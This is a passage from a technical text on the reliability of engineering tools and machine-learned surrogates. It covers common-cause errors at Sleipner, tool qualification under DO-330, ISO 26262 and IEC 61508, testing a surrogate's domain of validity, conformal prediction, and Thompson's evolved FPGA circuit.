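Adding reviewers lowers the second factor much less than people might expect if the reviewers depend on the same information. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of errors. If they are independent, both miss the same error 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 cases. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for dependent failures, in which a share β of each check's failures has a cause that defeats both:

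P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.2, this gives 1.16%, or about 1 in 86 cases. Nobody knows β for a typical design review, so the formula is more useful for showing how much dependence matters than for predicting a failure rate. At Sleipner the dependence was strong, because few people evaluated the results of the main analysis independently. After the accident, SINTEF repeated the calculation with different software and found much higher shear forces.

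A common-cause error is a fault from a shared source that defeats several designs or checks, and it can affect many firms at once. The American Concrete Institute's 1971 code had influenced the strength formula in the Norwegian code, and Collins and colleagues noted in 2000 that the American provisions remained unchanged. A reviewer who checked the tricell wall against the American code would probably have repeated the overestimate and taken the agreement as confirmation.

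Suppose that 100 firms each design a similar joint, and that each method has a 1% chance of a serious fault for that joint. If every firm uses its own independent method, the average number of faulty designs is one, and there is a 63% chance of at least one. If all the firms use the same method, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no design has the fault and a 1% chance that all 100 do. If all 100 have it, comparing designs between firms would not reveal it, and years could pass before the first failure.

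A shared tool also has advantages, because more users may find a fault sooner and the supplier can correct it for everyone, although the correction comes too late for structures already built. With learned tools, a shared source of error can be harder to see than a common program. Surrogates from two suppliers may have been trained on the same simulations, or on different simulations that used the same turbulence model. Two language models may have learned the same wrong formula from the same textbook. An engineer who uses one of these tools to check another needs to ask about the training data as well as the supplier.

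Sleipner involved conventional software, so it provides little evidence about how often learned tools contribute to accidents. The failures of learned tools described earlier, such as the wing optimizer that exploited its surrogate's errors, occurred in research, where other calculations exposed them. A real accident would also be hard to trace to such a tool. The Sleipner investigators could repeat the analysis because they had the geometry, the loads and the drawings. If a company never recorded that a surrogate had supplied a stress value, investigators might find the wrong value without learning its source.

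### When aviation standards require tool qualification

Standards for safety-related software require separate evidence for some tools, depending on how the tools' errors could reach the finished product. DO-178C is the main guidance for software on board civil aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools that engineers use to develop and check that software. US and European regulators recognise both documents in the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D*.

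According to FAS, a forum that clarifies these documents, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the guidance requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output. If engineers verify the output fully, the tool needs no qualification, however complicated it is. Pothon adds in *Dissimilar tools* that this verification can combine reviews, analyses and automatic checks by other tools, as long as together they satisfy every objective that applies to the output.

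When the condition applies, the company sorts the tool's use by three criteria:

- **Criterion 1.** The output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that generates flight code is an example.
- **Criterion 2.** The tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the company also uses its result to justify reducing some other step. Rapita Systems gives the example of a tool that tests a design model, where the company then does less testing of the code generated from that model.
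- **Criterion 3.** The tool could miss an error, but the company relies on it only for the step that it automates.

The criterion and the software level together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQL). Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the consequences become less serious down to level D. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* gives the full scheme:

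| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **Criterion 2** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Criterion 3** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to Rapita Systems, testing at TQL-1 approaches what level A software requires. At TQL-5, the company using the tool mainly has to state what the tool must do in the company's working environment and show by tests that it does so. This large gap makes sense if errors are independent, because a tool that inserts an error can cause harm by itself, while a tool that misses errors causes harm only if somebody has already made one.

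That reasoning is weaker when the same learned model helps create a design and then checks it. A design that exploits the model's errors, as the wing optimizer's design did, will also pass the model's check.

### How car and industrial standards classify tools

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses two questions. *Tool impact* is whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one. It is TI1 if this is impossible and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is how confident the company can be that something in its process will prevent or detect the wrong output, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

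| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, the standard lists four methods: relying on confidence from earlier use, evaluating how the supplier developed the tool, validating the tool, and developing the tool to a safety standard. For the most dangerous vehicle functions, it recommends the last two more strongly than relying on earlier use.

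The weak point of this method is that it relies on someone's judgement of how likely errors are to be detected. At Sleipner, a project manager could have listed internal reviews, an outside checker, manual checks of critical locations and the client's own review. Those checks would have seemed to justify TD1, but the correct rating for the error that occurred was close to TD3. An assessor can test such a judgement by picking one wrong output, such as a shear force that is half the true value, and asking who would notice it and from what information.

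IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, divides development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code of the safety system. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one in the code. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the code. The standard requires an assessment of how much the project relies on T2 and T3 tools. For T3 tools, it also requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification.

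### One stress predictor in three uses

A tool's class depends on how people use it, so the same program can need very different amounts of evidence in different uses. One example is a surrogate that predicts the peak stress in a metal bracket whose failure could kill someone. The standards above apply to software and electronic systems, so they classify the bracket surrogate only by analogy. The classification here assumes the most serious safety level.

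| Use | If the prediction is wrong | DO-330 | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking early concepts before a full conventional analysis | The team may develop a poor concept, and the later analysis should reveal it | No qualification | TCL1 | T1 |
| Replacing the stress analysis that sets the wall thickness | The factory may make brackets that are too thin | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | TCL3, unless a later check would reliably detect the error | T3 |
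| Checking an engineer's own analysis | An existing mistake may go unnoticed | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on the remaining checks | T2 |

The first row applies only if the full analysis takes place. If the project falls behind schedule and a manager accepts the surrogate's figure for the chosen concept, the second row applies instead, even though the tool has not changed. It is therefore sensible to record the later analysis as a condition of the classification.

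In the second row, the applicable criterion depends largely on whether the prediction determines the design or only confirms it. If an engineer has already chosen the thickness and the surrogate confirms it, criterion 3 may apply. If the company also cancels a physical load test because the predicted stress is low, the use meets criterion 2 and the level rises to TQL-4. A wrong prediction could lead to the same broken bracket in each case, so a lower qualification level is little reassurance if the engineer used the surrogate to choose the thickness.

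The third row is the least demanding if the company requires a complete human check anyway and runs the surrogate as an extra, because then nobody relies on the surrogate and it needs no qualification. But a surrogate trained on results from the same finite element program, with similar meshing, may well give the same wrong answer as the engineer. At Sleipner, a surrogate trained on models with four elements along the wall would have been of little use.

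Structural engineers usually work under other rules. US airworthiness regulations for large aircraft let a manufacturer rely on structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, and otherwise require tests. A surrogate with a good record on conventional wings would not meet this condition for a very different wing. Some professional guidance uses tiers of risk instead. Where no rule applies, engineers can still decide how much checking a tool needs by asking the two questions in ISO 26262: what harm could a wrong output cause, and what would catch it before anyone builds the product?

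### Why learned tools are difficult to qualify

At the higher levels, qualification depends on how the tool was built. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the corresponding demands on level A software require developers to trace every requirement through the design to the source code and its tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works correctly. A trained network cannot meet the usual form of this demand, because its individual weights don't correspond to requirements. Zietsman quotes a European study that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

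The specification of a learned component is also always incomplete. The National Academies observe that data specify the component's correct behaviour, and no data set can cover every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly between the cases in its training data. Mathematical proofs exist for some narrow properties, but the methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Their report is about learned components inside products, but the same limits apply to a surrogate on an engineer's computer.

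FAS states that, for tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the programs that developers use to build or verify the tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a surrogate, this could include the training program, the data-cleaning scripts and perhaps the simulator that produced the training cases. A supplier that assembled these from open-source packages would have a lot of work to do.

TQL-5 is easier to reach because it depends much less on how developers built the tool. A learned tool may therefore be easier to qualify as a checker than as a generator. The company still has to define what counts as a correct result and which inputs the tool must handle correctly. Changing the tool's version can invalidate the qualification evidence.

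### Qualifying the check instead of the tool

A tool does not need to be qualified if someone verifies its output, so a company can often put its effort into a simpler tool that checks the complicated tool's output. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied this approach for NASA with model checkers, which are large, difficult-to-qualify programs that try to prove that a design always satisfies some property. They had the model checkers produce a certificate, a written proof that a separate program could check, and studied whether a company could qualify that checking program instead of the model checker.

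The same arrangement suits many learned tools. For the displacement check described earlier, the company would qualify the short program that tests whether a proposed u satisfies Ku = f, and would not need to justify the network's weights.

However, the check must cover everything the replaced process covered. At Sleipner, applying V = pL/2 to each tricell wall would have shown that the calculated shear force was too low, but not that the code formula overestimated the wall's strength. Where no quick check exists, as with fatigue life, the company has to qualify the tool, test the product or keep the conventional analysis.

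### Standards in preparation

Aviation bodies are writing rules for learned systems, but the main ones were unfinished as of June 2026. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are jointly developing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. Its target date was December 2026, according to Zietsman, who describes it as a shift in the kind of evidence developers provide. They would show that they have fully described a system's operating conditions, trace the model to its data, and state statistical limits on its performance. EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposes guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation.

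In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety in general. Technical reports give information but set no requirements. The two organisations have been drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, to go further.

This work mainly concerns AI inside products, such as a vision system on an aircraft. It offers little that directly replaces tool qualification for an engineer using a surrogate to design a bracket. The required evidence is still relevant, because a description of operating conditions with statistical limits on error is close to what the engineer needs to know about the surrogate's domain of validity.

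## Measuring where a tool works and where it fails

A tool's domain of validity is the range of inputs and conditions for which there is evidence that it is accurate enough. The accuracy required depends on the job. For the bracket surrogate, an engineer might require that it never underestimate the peak stress by more than 5%, but tolerate larger overestimates, which usually waste material without endangering anyone. Tests can then show where the tool stays within that limit.

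### A worked example

A cantilever is a beam held rigidly at one end. When a load P hangs from its free end, elementary beam theory gives the deflection there as

δ = PL³ / (3EI),

where L is the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a property of the cross-section. Suppose an engineer doesn't know this formula and has only three measurements, at lengths of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. If the deflection at 1 m counts as one unit, the measurements are 1, 3.375 and 8. The quadratic through these points is

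Q(L) = 4.5L² − 6.5L + 3,

and it can serve as a very small surrogate.

| Length (m) | True deflection | Quadratic | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | +600% |
| 1.2 | 1.728 | 1.68 | −2.8% |
| 2.2 | 10.65 | 10.48 | −1.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | −11% |
| 4 | 64 | 49 | −23% |

Between 1 and 2 m the quadratic's error never exceeds 3%, so every test in that range would give a good result. At 4 m it underestimates the deflection by 23%, which is unsafe because a beam that seems to meet its deflection limit may exceed it. A test just outside the range would not reveal the problem, since the error at 2.2 m is smaller than at 1.2 m. Below about 0.72 m, the quadratic wrongly predicts that shortening the beam makes it bend more.

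The engineer could instead have plotted the logarithm of deflection against the logarithm of length. The three points then lie on a straight line with a slope of 3, and extending the line to 4 m gives exactly 64. Both models fit the measurements perfectly, so the engineer cannot tell from the measurements which one to trust at 4 m. The cubic law is also limited, because it assumes small deflections and ignores shear deformation, which matters in short, deep beams.

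### Listing the training conditions

The first step is to list the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data. These ranges are not enough, because they don't show which combinations of inputs are missing. For example, a surrogate model for brackets might be trained on walls of 2 to 10 mm and loads of 1 to 20 kilonewtons, from designs that put heavy loads only on thick walls. A 2 mm wall under 20 kilonewtons would then be within both ranges but far from every training case.

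The list should also include whatever stayed the same during training, such as the material, the supports, the temperature and the simulator's mesh settings. If all the training brackets were made of the same steel, there is no evidence of how the tool performs on aluminium.

A learned tool can become less accurate when it predicts beyond the time period its training data covered. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) describes a surrogate model that predicts how an alloy's internal structure changes. In one case, its relative errors were below 5% within the training period and reached 15–20% beyond it. Such a surrogate starts each prediction from the previous one, so its errors tend to accumulate.

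### Holding out whole families

Developers often choose test cases at random from the same pool as the training cases. If the pool contains twenty variants of each bracket, nearly every test case has a similar variant in the training set, and the test mostly measures how well the surrogate interpolates between variants of the same bracket. To find out how it handles an unfamiliar bracket, developers need to keep every variant of that bracket out of training.

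An engineer who fits a quadratic to the beam measurements at 1, 1.25 and 1.5 m will find errors below 0.5% in that range. If they have kept the 2 m measurement aside, they will find that the fit underestimates it by 4.7%, an error about ten times as large. This gives them reason not to extrapolate, though they still won't know the error at 4 m.

*Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (2026) applies the method to five families of cars. The researchers trained each surrogate on 411 samples from four of the families. On other cars from those four, its average error was below 8 newtons, about 2% of the total drag. They then tested it on the fifth family without retraining, leaving out a different family each time. *CarBench* (2025), a benchmark for car aerodynamics, includes similar tests that hold out whole body types. In one, the surrogate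 must make predictions for all 5,332 fastback designs without training on any of them.

*HGPTrans* (2026), which tests a drag surrogate on real vehicles, notes that such models tend to capture differences between vehicle families more reliably than small differences between variants of the same car. A good overall score can hide this weakness. Suppose drag coefficients vary across a fleet with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the surrogate's typical error is 0.005. The surrogate then explains over 98% of the variation (1 − (0.005/0.04)² = 0.984), but it cannot reliably rank two mirror designs whose drag coefficients differ by 0.002. *HGPTrans* recommends its model for early screening, with conventional simulation for the final validation.

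### Testing the edges

One systematic way to test the edges appears in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026). The surrogate has five inputs that describe the reactor's operating conditions. In one test, a single input moves beyond its training maximum while the others stay within their ranges. If d is the distance as a fraction of the training range, the new value is

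x = x_max + d (x_max − x_min).

Repeating this for each input shows which inputs the surrogate is most sensitive to. A separate test uses cases inside the training ranges but concentrates on those near the boundaries. Such cases can be common. If ten inputs vary independently and uniformly, about 65% of cases have at least one input in the top or bottom 5% of its range (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65).

Errors can appear abruptly at the edge of the training data's range. *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design* (2026) examines a surrogate whose training data included waveguide layers up to 500 nanometres thick. The researchers increased this thickness in one design from 80 nanometres to 1 micrometre, keeping all other layers constant. Beyond 500 nanometres, the surrogate diverged from the simulation and immediately predicted the wrong direction for the trend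 in the laser's internal loss.

A surrogate can become more accurate just outside its training range before its accuracy falls. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) tested models of flexible robot arms, each trained on 80,000 examples. When the design parameters were up to 5% outside the training range, accuracy rose from 90% to as much as 97%, and it fell only further out. The new designs had stiffer arms that moved less, so their shapes were easier to predict. An engineer who stopped testing at 5% might have concluded that the model extrapolates well. It is therefore sensible to keep testing further outside the range until the surrogate fails, and to examine why the error changes along the way.

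### Comparing with physical measurements

All these tests can use the simulator as the reference, but the real part may behave differently. The total error is the sum of two parts:

real value − surrogate = (real value − simulator) + (simulator − surrogate).

If the simulator can be wrong by 5 megapascals and the surrogate can differ from it by 2, the surrogate can be wrong by 7. The two errors can also cancel, so agreement with a single measurement may be luck.

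For *RealPDEBench*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) assembled 736 sequences of measured and simulated data from five systems, including flow around cylinders and foils and a burning mixture of ammonia, methane and air. For the flows, they calculated the water's velocity from high-speed images of tiny, laser-lit glass spheres in a water tunnel. They trained models on simulations, on measurements, or on simulations followed by measurements, and always tested them on measurements. The simulated and measured data differed significantly, but training on simulations first consistently improved accuracy. A company with thousands of simulations and only a few dozen physical tests could probably train on both in the same order, if it keeps some of the physical tests for the final comparison.

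Measurements contain errors too. Hu and colleagues mention camera noise and incoming water that was not perfectly uniform. The choice of which quantity to measure also matters. *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* (2026) points out that a small average error in a flow field does not guarantee that the surrogate reproduces the flow's fluctuations, and those fluctuations could shake a part loose.

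*Automatic-Differentiation-Enabled Finite Element Model Updating* (2026) fitted small networks to describe how a rubber-like material responds to stretching, and compared the predicted displacements with camera measurements of a real specimen. This comparison is too easy to pass, because the specimen's shape and the way it was held largely determined the displacements, so even a poor material model could predict them well. The displacement error was about ten times less sensitive to the choice of training data than the stress error. An engineer who needs stresses should therefore not accept a model just because its displacements match. A readable form did not make extrapolation safe either, since the more readable of the two network types produced exponentially growing errors beyond the stretch in its training data.

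### Published evidence on accuracy

Older claims about learned fluid simulation need some caution. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that compared the speed of machine learning and conventional solvers on fluid-related equations. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage for machine learning, 60 (79%) made a weak comparison. Many timed an approximate network against the slow, highly accurate solver that produced its training data. A conventional solver can also run much faster on a coarser mesh, with some loss of accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that the network is faster at equal accuracy. Other papers compared the network with an inefficient solver.

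McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons between learned and conventional solvers using stronger conventional methods, which beat the learned solver in seven. They mostly picked highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, and their review predates current networks, so it is weak evidence about the speed of today's surrogates. The review still suggests a useful precaution. Before accepting an opaque tool for its speed, a company can check how accurate a coarse conventional simulation would be in the same time.

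More recently, *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) directly tested accuracy under changed conditions, using simulations of four industrial problems with between 512 and 5,000 cases each. Experts identified the most influential input for each problem. *SIMSHIFT* then trained surrogates on one part of that input's range and tested them on another. The table gives the normalised error for three of the problems and three kinds of network, within the training range and then outside it, for a change of medium difficulty.

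| Network | Hot rolling of metal | Sheet metal forming | Electric motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GraphSAGE** | 0.025 → 0.262 | 0.079 → 0.181 | 0.234 → 0.308 |
| **PointNet** | 0.035 → 0.305 | 0.104 → 0.152 | 0.188 → 0.266 |
| **Transolver** | 0.027 → 0.940 | 0.067 → 0.072 | 0.059 → 0.057 |

Outside its training range, Transolver lost no accuracy on the electric motor, but its error on hot rolling grew about 35-fold. On hot rolling, it was more accurate than PointNet within the training range and three times worse outside it. A good score on familiar cases, or a good record on another problem, is therefore little evidence of how well a surrogate will extrapolate. The size of the change in the inputs can also be a misleading guide. Accuracy fell more where the simulated results differed more between the training range and the new range, but measuring that difference requires simulations from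 the new range.

Setinek and colleagues also tried training methods that use inputs from the new range without their simulated results. The best of these reduced the overall error on every problem, but not always the error an engineer would care about. For Transolver on sheet metal forming, the overall error fell from 0.072 to 0.055, while the error in the stress along the sheet's centre line rose from 0.032 to 0.132.

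### Average errors and worst errors

A tool's average error can be small even when its worst errors are dangerous. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, Wade and Teferra (2026) studied heat flow in a plate whose edges stay at 700 kelvin. Four random numbers determine the heat source inside the plate. They compared neural networks on 1,500 test cases, using finite element results as the reference. In the more variable of two data sets, the hottest case reached 409 kelvin above the edge temperature.

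One network had an average relative error of 0.56%, comparable to a published result for a similar model, but its worst error was 211 kelvin. The percentage is small partly because it is relative to the absolute temperature. In half of the cases, no point was hotter than about 712 kelvin. A network that returned 700 kelvin everywhere would have been within 1.7% on all of those cases.

The two other networks had the same structure, but one learned from simulation results and the other from the heat equation. The largest error in each case averaged 1.70% of the maximum temperature rise for the network that learned from simulation results and 1.89% for the other. However, the first network's worst error was 60 kelvin, compared with 29 for the second. An engineer who compared only the averages would have chosen the network with about twice the worst-case error.

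The largest errors came from cases that were hotter than anything in training. In one of these, from the less variable data set, the true peak was 783 kelvin, 17 kelvin above the training maximum of 766, but the network predicted a peak only 5.7 kelvin above that maximum. Such an underestimate would be particularly harmful in a surrogate for stress, because it would make the cases that might break the part look safer than they are.

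Wade and Teferra then looked for a warning sign of large errors. A predicted peak higher than any the network had given for its training cases was a much better sign than an input outside the region spanned by those cases, which did not necessarily lead to a large error. A user can check for such a peak without running another simulation. The absence of a warning is less informative, because a network that underestimates extreme cases could also predict a peak just below the threshold for one of them.

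Building physical knowledge into a model can help it extrapolate, as the logarithmic plot did for the beam. *Physics-Informed Reduced-Order Operator Learning for Hyperelasticity in Continuum Micromechanics* (2026) describes a surrogate model for stresses inside a fibre-reinforced material. Trained on only ten restricted loading sequences, the surrogate had a stress-field error of 1.92% for loads outside the training range. A user still needs to test a model in the new range to know whether it has extrapolated well.

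### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a tool fails with probability p each time someone uses it, where failure has a definition such as "underestimates the peak stress by more than 5%". The probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run of successes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

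p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 successes the limit is therefore about 1%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If a company uses the tool 5,000 times a year, a limit of 1% still allows for 50 bad predictions a year. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need some 470 tests to support 1%.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites this bound and notes that such guarantees depend on how the cases were sampled and on the exact configuration of the tool. In practice, several assumptions need checking:

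- **The tests represent actual use.** They should be a random sample of the cases engineers will give the tool. An optimiser does not choose designs at random, so the bound does not cover the designs it selects.
- **The tests are independent.** Hundreds of variants of one car may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If a surrogate succeeded on all five held-out vehicle families, the exact limit for a new family would be 45%, however many variants each family contained.
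- **Nothing changes afterwards.** The bound applies to one version of the tool and one definition of failure, so an update calls for new tests.
- **The reference is good enough to reveal a failure.** A simulator that is itself wrong by 10% cannot show whether a surrogate is within 5% of reality.
- **The test cases are new to the developers.** If they used the cases to choose between versions of the surrogate, the results will look better than they should.

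The limit also differs from one part of the domain to another. Suppose 150 of the 200 brackets in the earlier example had thick walls and 50 had thin ones, and all six underestimates were for brackets with thin walls. The 95% upper limit on the rate of underestimates is then 2% for thick walls and about 22% for thin ones. A company could reasonably allow the surrogate only for brackets with thick walls.

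### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation sets much stricter targets. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the example of flight control, where the probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same bound, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

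Butler and Finelli drew this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several separately developed versions of a program and comparing their outputs. The combined failure rate would be very low if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that demonstrating this independence would take a similarly impractical amount of testing.

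Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer has no strong earlier evidence about a tool, then after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To be 99.9% confident that the tool will not fail in the next 10 hours, the observer needs about 10,000 hours without failure. Strong earlier evidence can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then depends on the earlier evidence, which needs its own justification.

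An engineering surrogate rarely has to meet such a target alone, because a later check can catch its errors, as long as whatever caused the errors does not also affect the check.

Another way to claim very low error rates is to assume a shape for the distribution of errors. Levy and Perl's RoMA method does this for networks that classify images. It makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and calculates the probability that a score crosses a critical level. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's results differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1%, and it ran in under 16 minutes instead of hours.

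The method needs far fewer tests, but its estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. If the critical level is six standard deviations above the average, the probability of exceeding it is about 10⁻⁹ under a normal distribution. The average and standard deviation alone show only that the probability is at most 1 in 37. A few thousand samples contain almost no information about events that far from the average. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not hold everywhere, and the peak temperatures in Wade and Teferra's study had a much heavier tail than a normal distribution.

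### Putting an interval around a prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to turn past errors into an interval with a stated probability of containing the true value. It works with any surrogate and needs no access to the weights. The engineer takes n calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training. For each case, with true value y and prediction f(x), the score is the size of the error:

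s = |y − f(x)|.

The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If that score is q, the interval for a new case runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, because the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores.

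Suppose there are 99 calibration brackets and α is 0.05, so k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 12 megapascals and the surrogate predicts 180, the 95% interval is 168 to 192 megapascals. When only underestimates are dangerous, the engineer can use s = y − f(x) instead to get an upper limit on the stress.

The guarantee holds on average across all cases. Intervals could be right for 99% of thick walls and 60% of thin ones and still reach 95% overall if thin walls are uncommon. Calibrating separately for thin walls solves this if there are enough of them. High confidence also requires many calibration cases, at least 9,999 for an interval that holds with 99.99% probability, because k cannot be larger than n.

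*Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) applies conformal prediction to car surrogates that can predict a single drag coefficient or values such as pressure across the whole surface. If each of 10,000 surface points has its own 95% interval, about 500 true values per car will fall outside their intervals on average. An engineer who needs the intervals to hold across the entire map can use the largest error anywhere on each car as that car's score. The 95% coverage then applies to all points at once, but the intervals are wider.

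### Accepting only confident answers

A surrogate does not have to answer every question. If it comes with a measure of uncertainty u(x), the company can accept a prediction only when u(x) is below a threshold τ and send the other cases to a conventional simulation. Two numbers describe how well this works:

coverage = P(u(x) ≤ τ)

selective risk = P(prediction fails | u(x) ≤ τ).

Coverage here means the share of cases the tool answers. (In conformal prediction, it means how often the interval contains the true value.) Suppose a surrogate fails on 40 of 1,000 test cases. The company accepts the 700 cases with the lowest uncertainty, and the surrogate fails on seven of them. Coverage is 70%, and the selective risk, which is the failure rate among accepted cases, is 1%, compared with 4% for all cases. The 95% upper limit on the selective risk is just under 2%.

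This calculation is valid only if the company fixed the threshold before looking at these cases. Tan describes methods that choose the threshold from data and keep the selective risk below a target with a stated confidence, while accepting as many cases as possible. He also requires a minimum coverage, because a tool can achieve a very low risk by accepting almost no cases.

The method depends on the uncertainty measure being higher for wrong answers. A common measure is disagreement between several models. Because models can share errors, Tan treats their agreement as a signal that needs calibration against known correct answers.

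### When conditions change

Conformal prediction and selective acceptance both assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. For example, calibrating the quadratic for the cantilever on beams between 1 and 2 m would give an interval of at most about 3% either side of the prediction. That interval is valid for beams like those used in calibration, but at 4 m it runs from roughly 47.5 to 50.5, while the true value is 64.

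A tool can also lose accuracy after changes less obvious than a longer beam. The National Academies report that medical models trained on images from particular MRI scanners are less accurate on images from other machines. An engineering surrogate could similarly become less accurate when the simulator is updated, the steel comes from a different supplier, or a new team has different design habits.

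Some changes can be corrected. If the relation between inputs and results has stayed the same and only the mix of cases is different, the engineer can give more weight to the test cases that have become more common:

average error in new use = average over old cases of w(x) × error, with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

where p_new and p_old are how often an input x occurs in the new and old conditions. If thin walls rise from 10% of the work to 40%, each thin-walled test case counts four times as much. The correction requires at least some old cases of every kind that occurs in the new work. No weighting of beams between 1 and 2 m can reveal the error at 4 m, so the engineer has to measure or simulate a longer beam.

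## Checking a design that nobody can explain

An engineer who doubts a surrogate's prediction for a 4 m beam can check it against beam theory. But a design generator can propose an object that works for reasons nobody knows, so there may be no theory to use for checking it. A small electronic circuit from the mid-1990s is a well-documented example.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, wanted an evolutionary algorithm to use all of a chip's physical behaviour, including behaviour its makers never intended. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes his experiment with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit depends on bits that a user loads into its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could combine signals from its four neighbours or pass them on. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner.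 Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally time the signal with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible.

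The algorithm started with 50 random strings. For each one, a computer loaded the string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. In simplified form, the score was

score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|.

The algorithm copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It made the other 49 by recombining strings, favoring those with high scores, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

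The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Logic gates consist of transistors that normally switch fully on or off, and the circuit apparently relied on how they behave between those two states.

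Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program held randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1 and kept each change that did not lower the score. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without harming performance. Some of them had no connecting path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

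The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip was at about 31 ± 5 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

When he loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuits could therefore adapt easily, but the one an engineer would have chosen depended partly on the region where it had evolved.

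### Wireless chips from Princeton and IIT Madras

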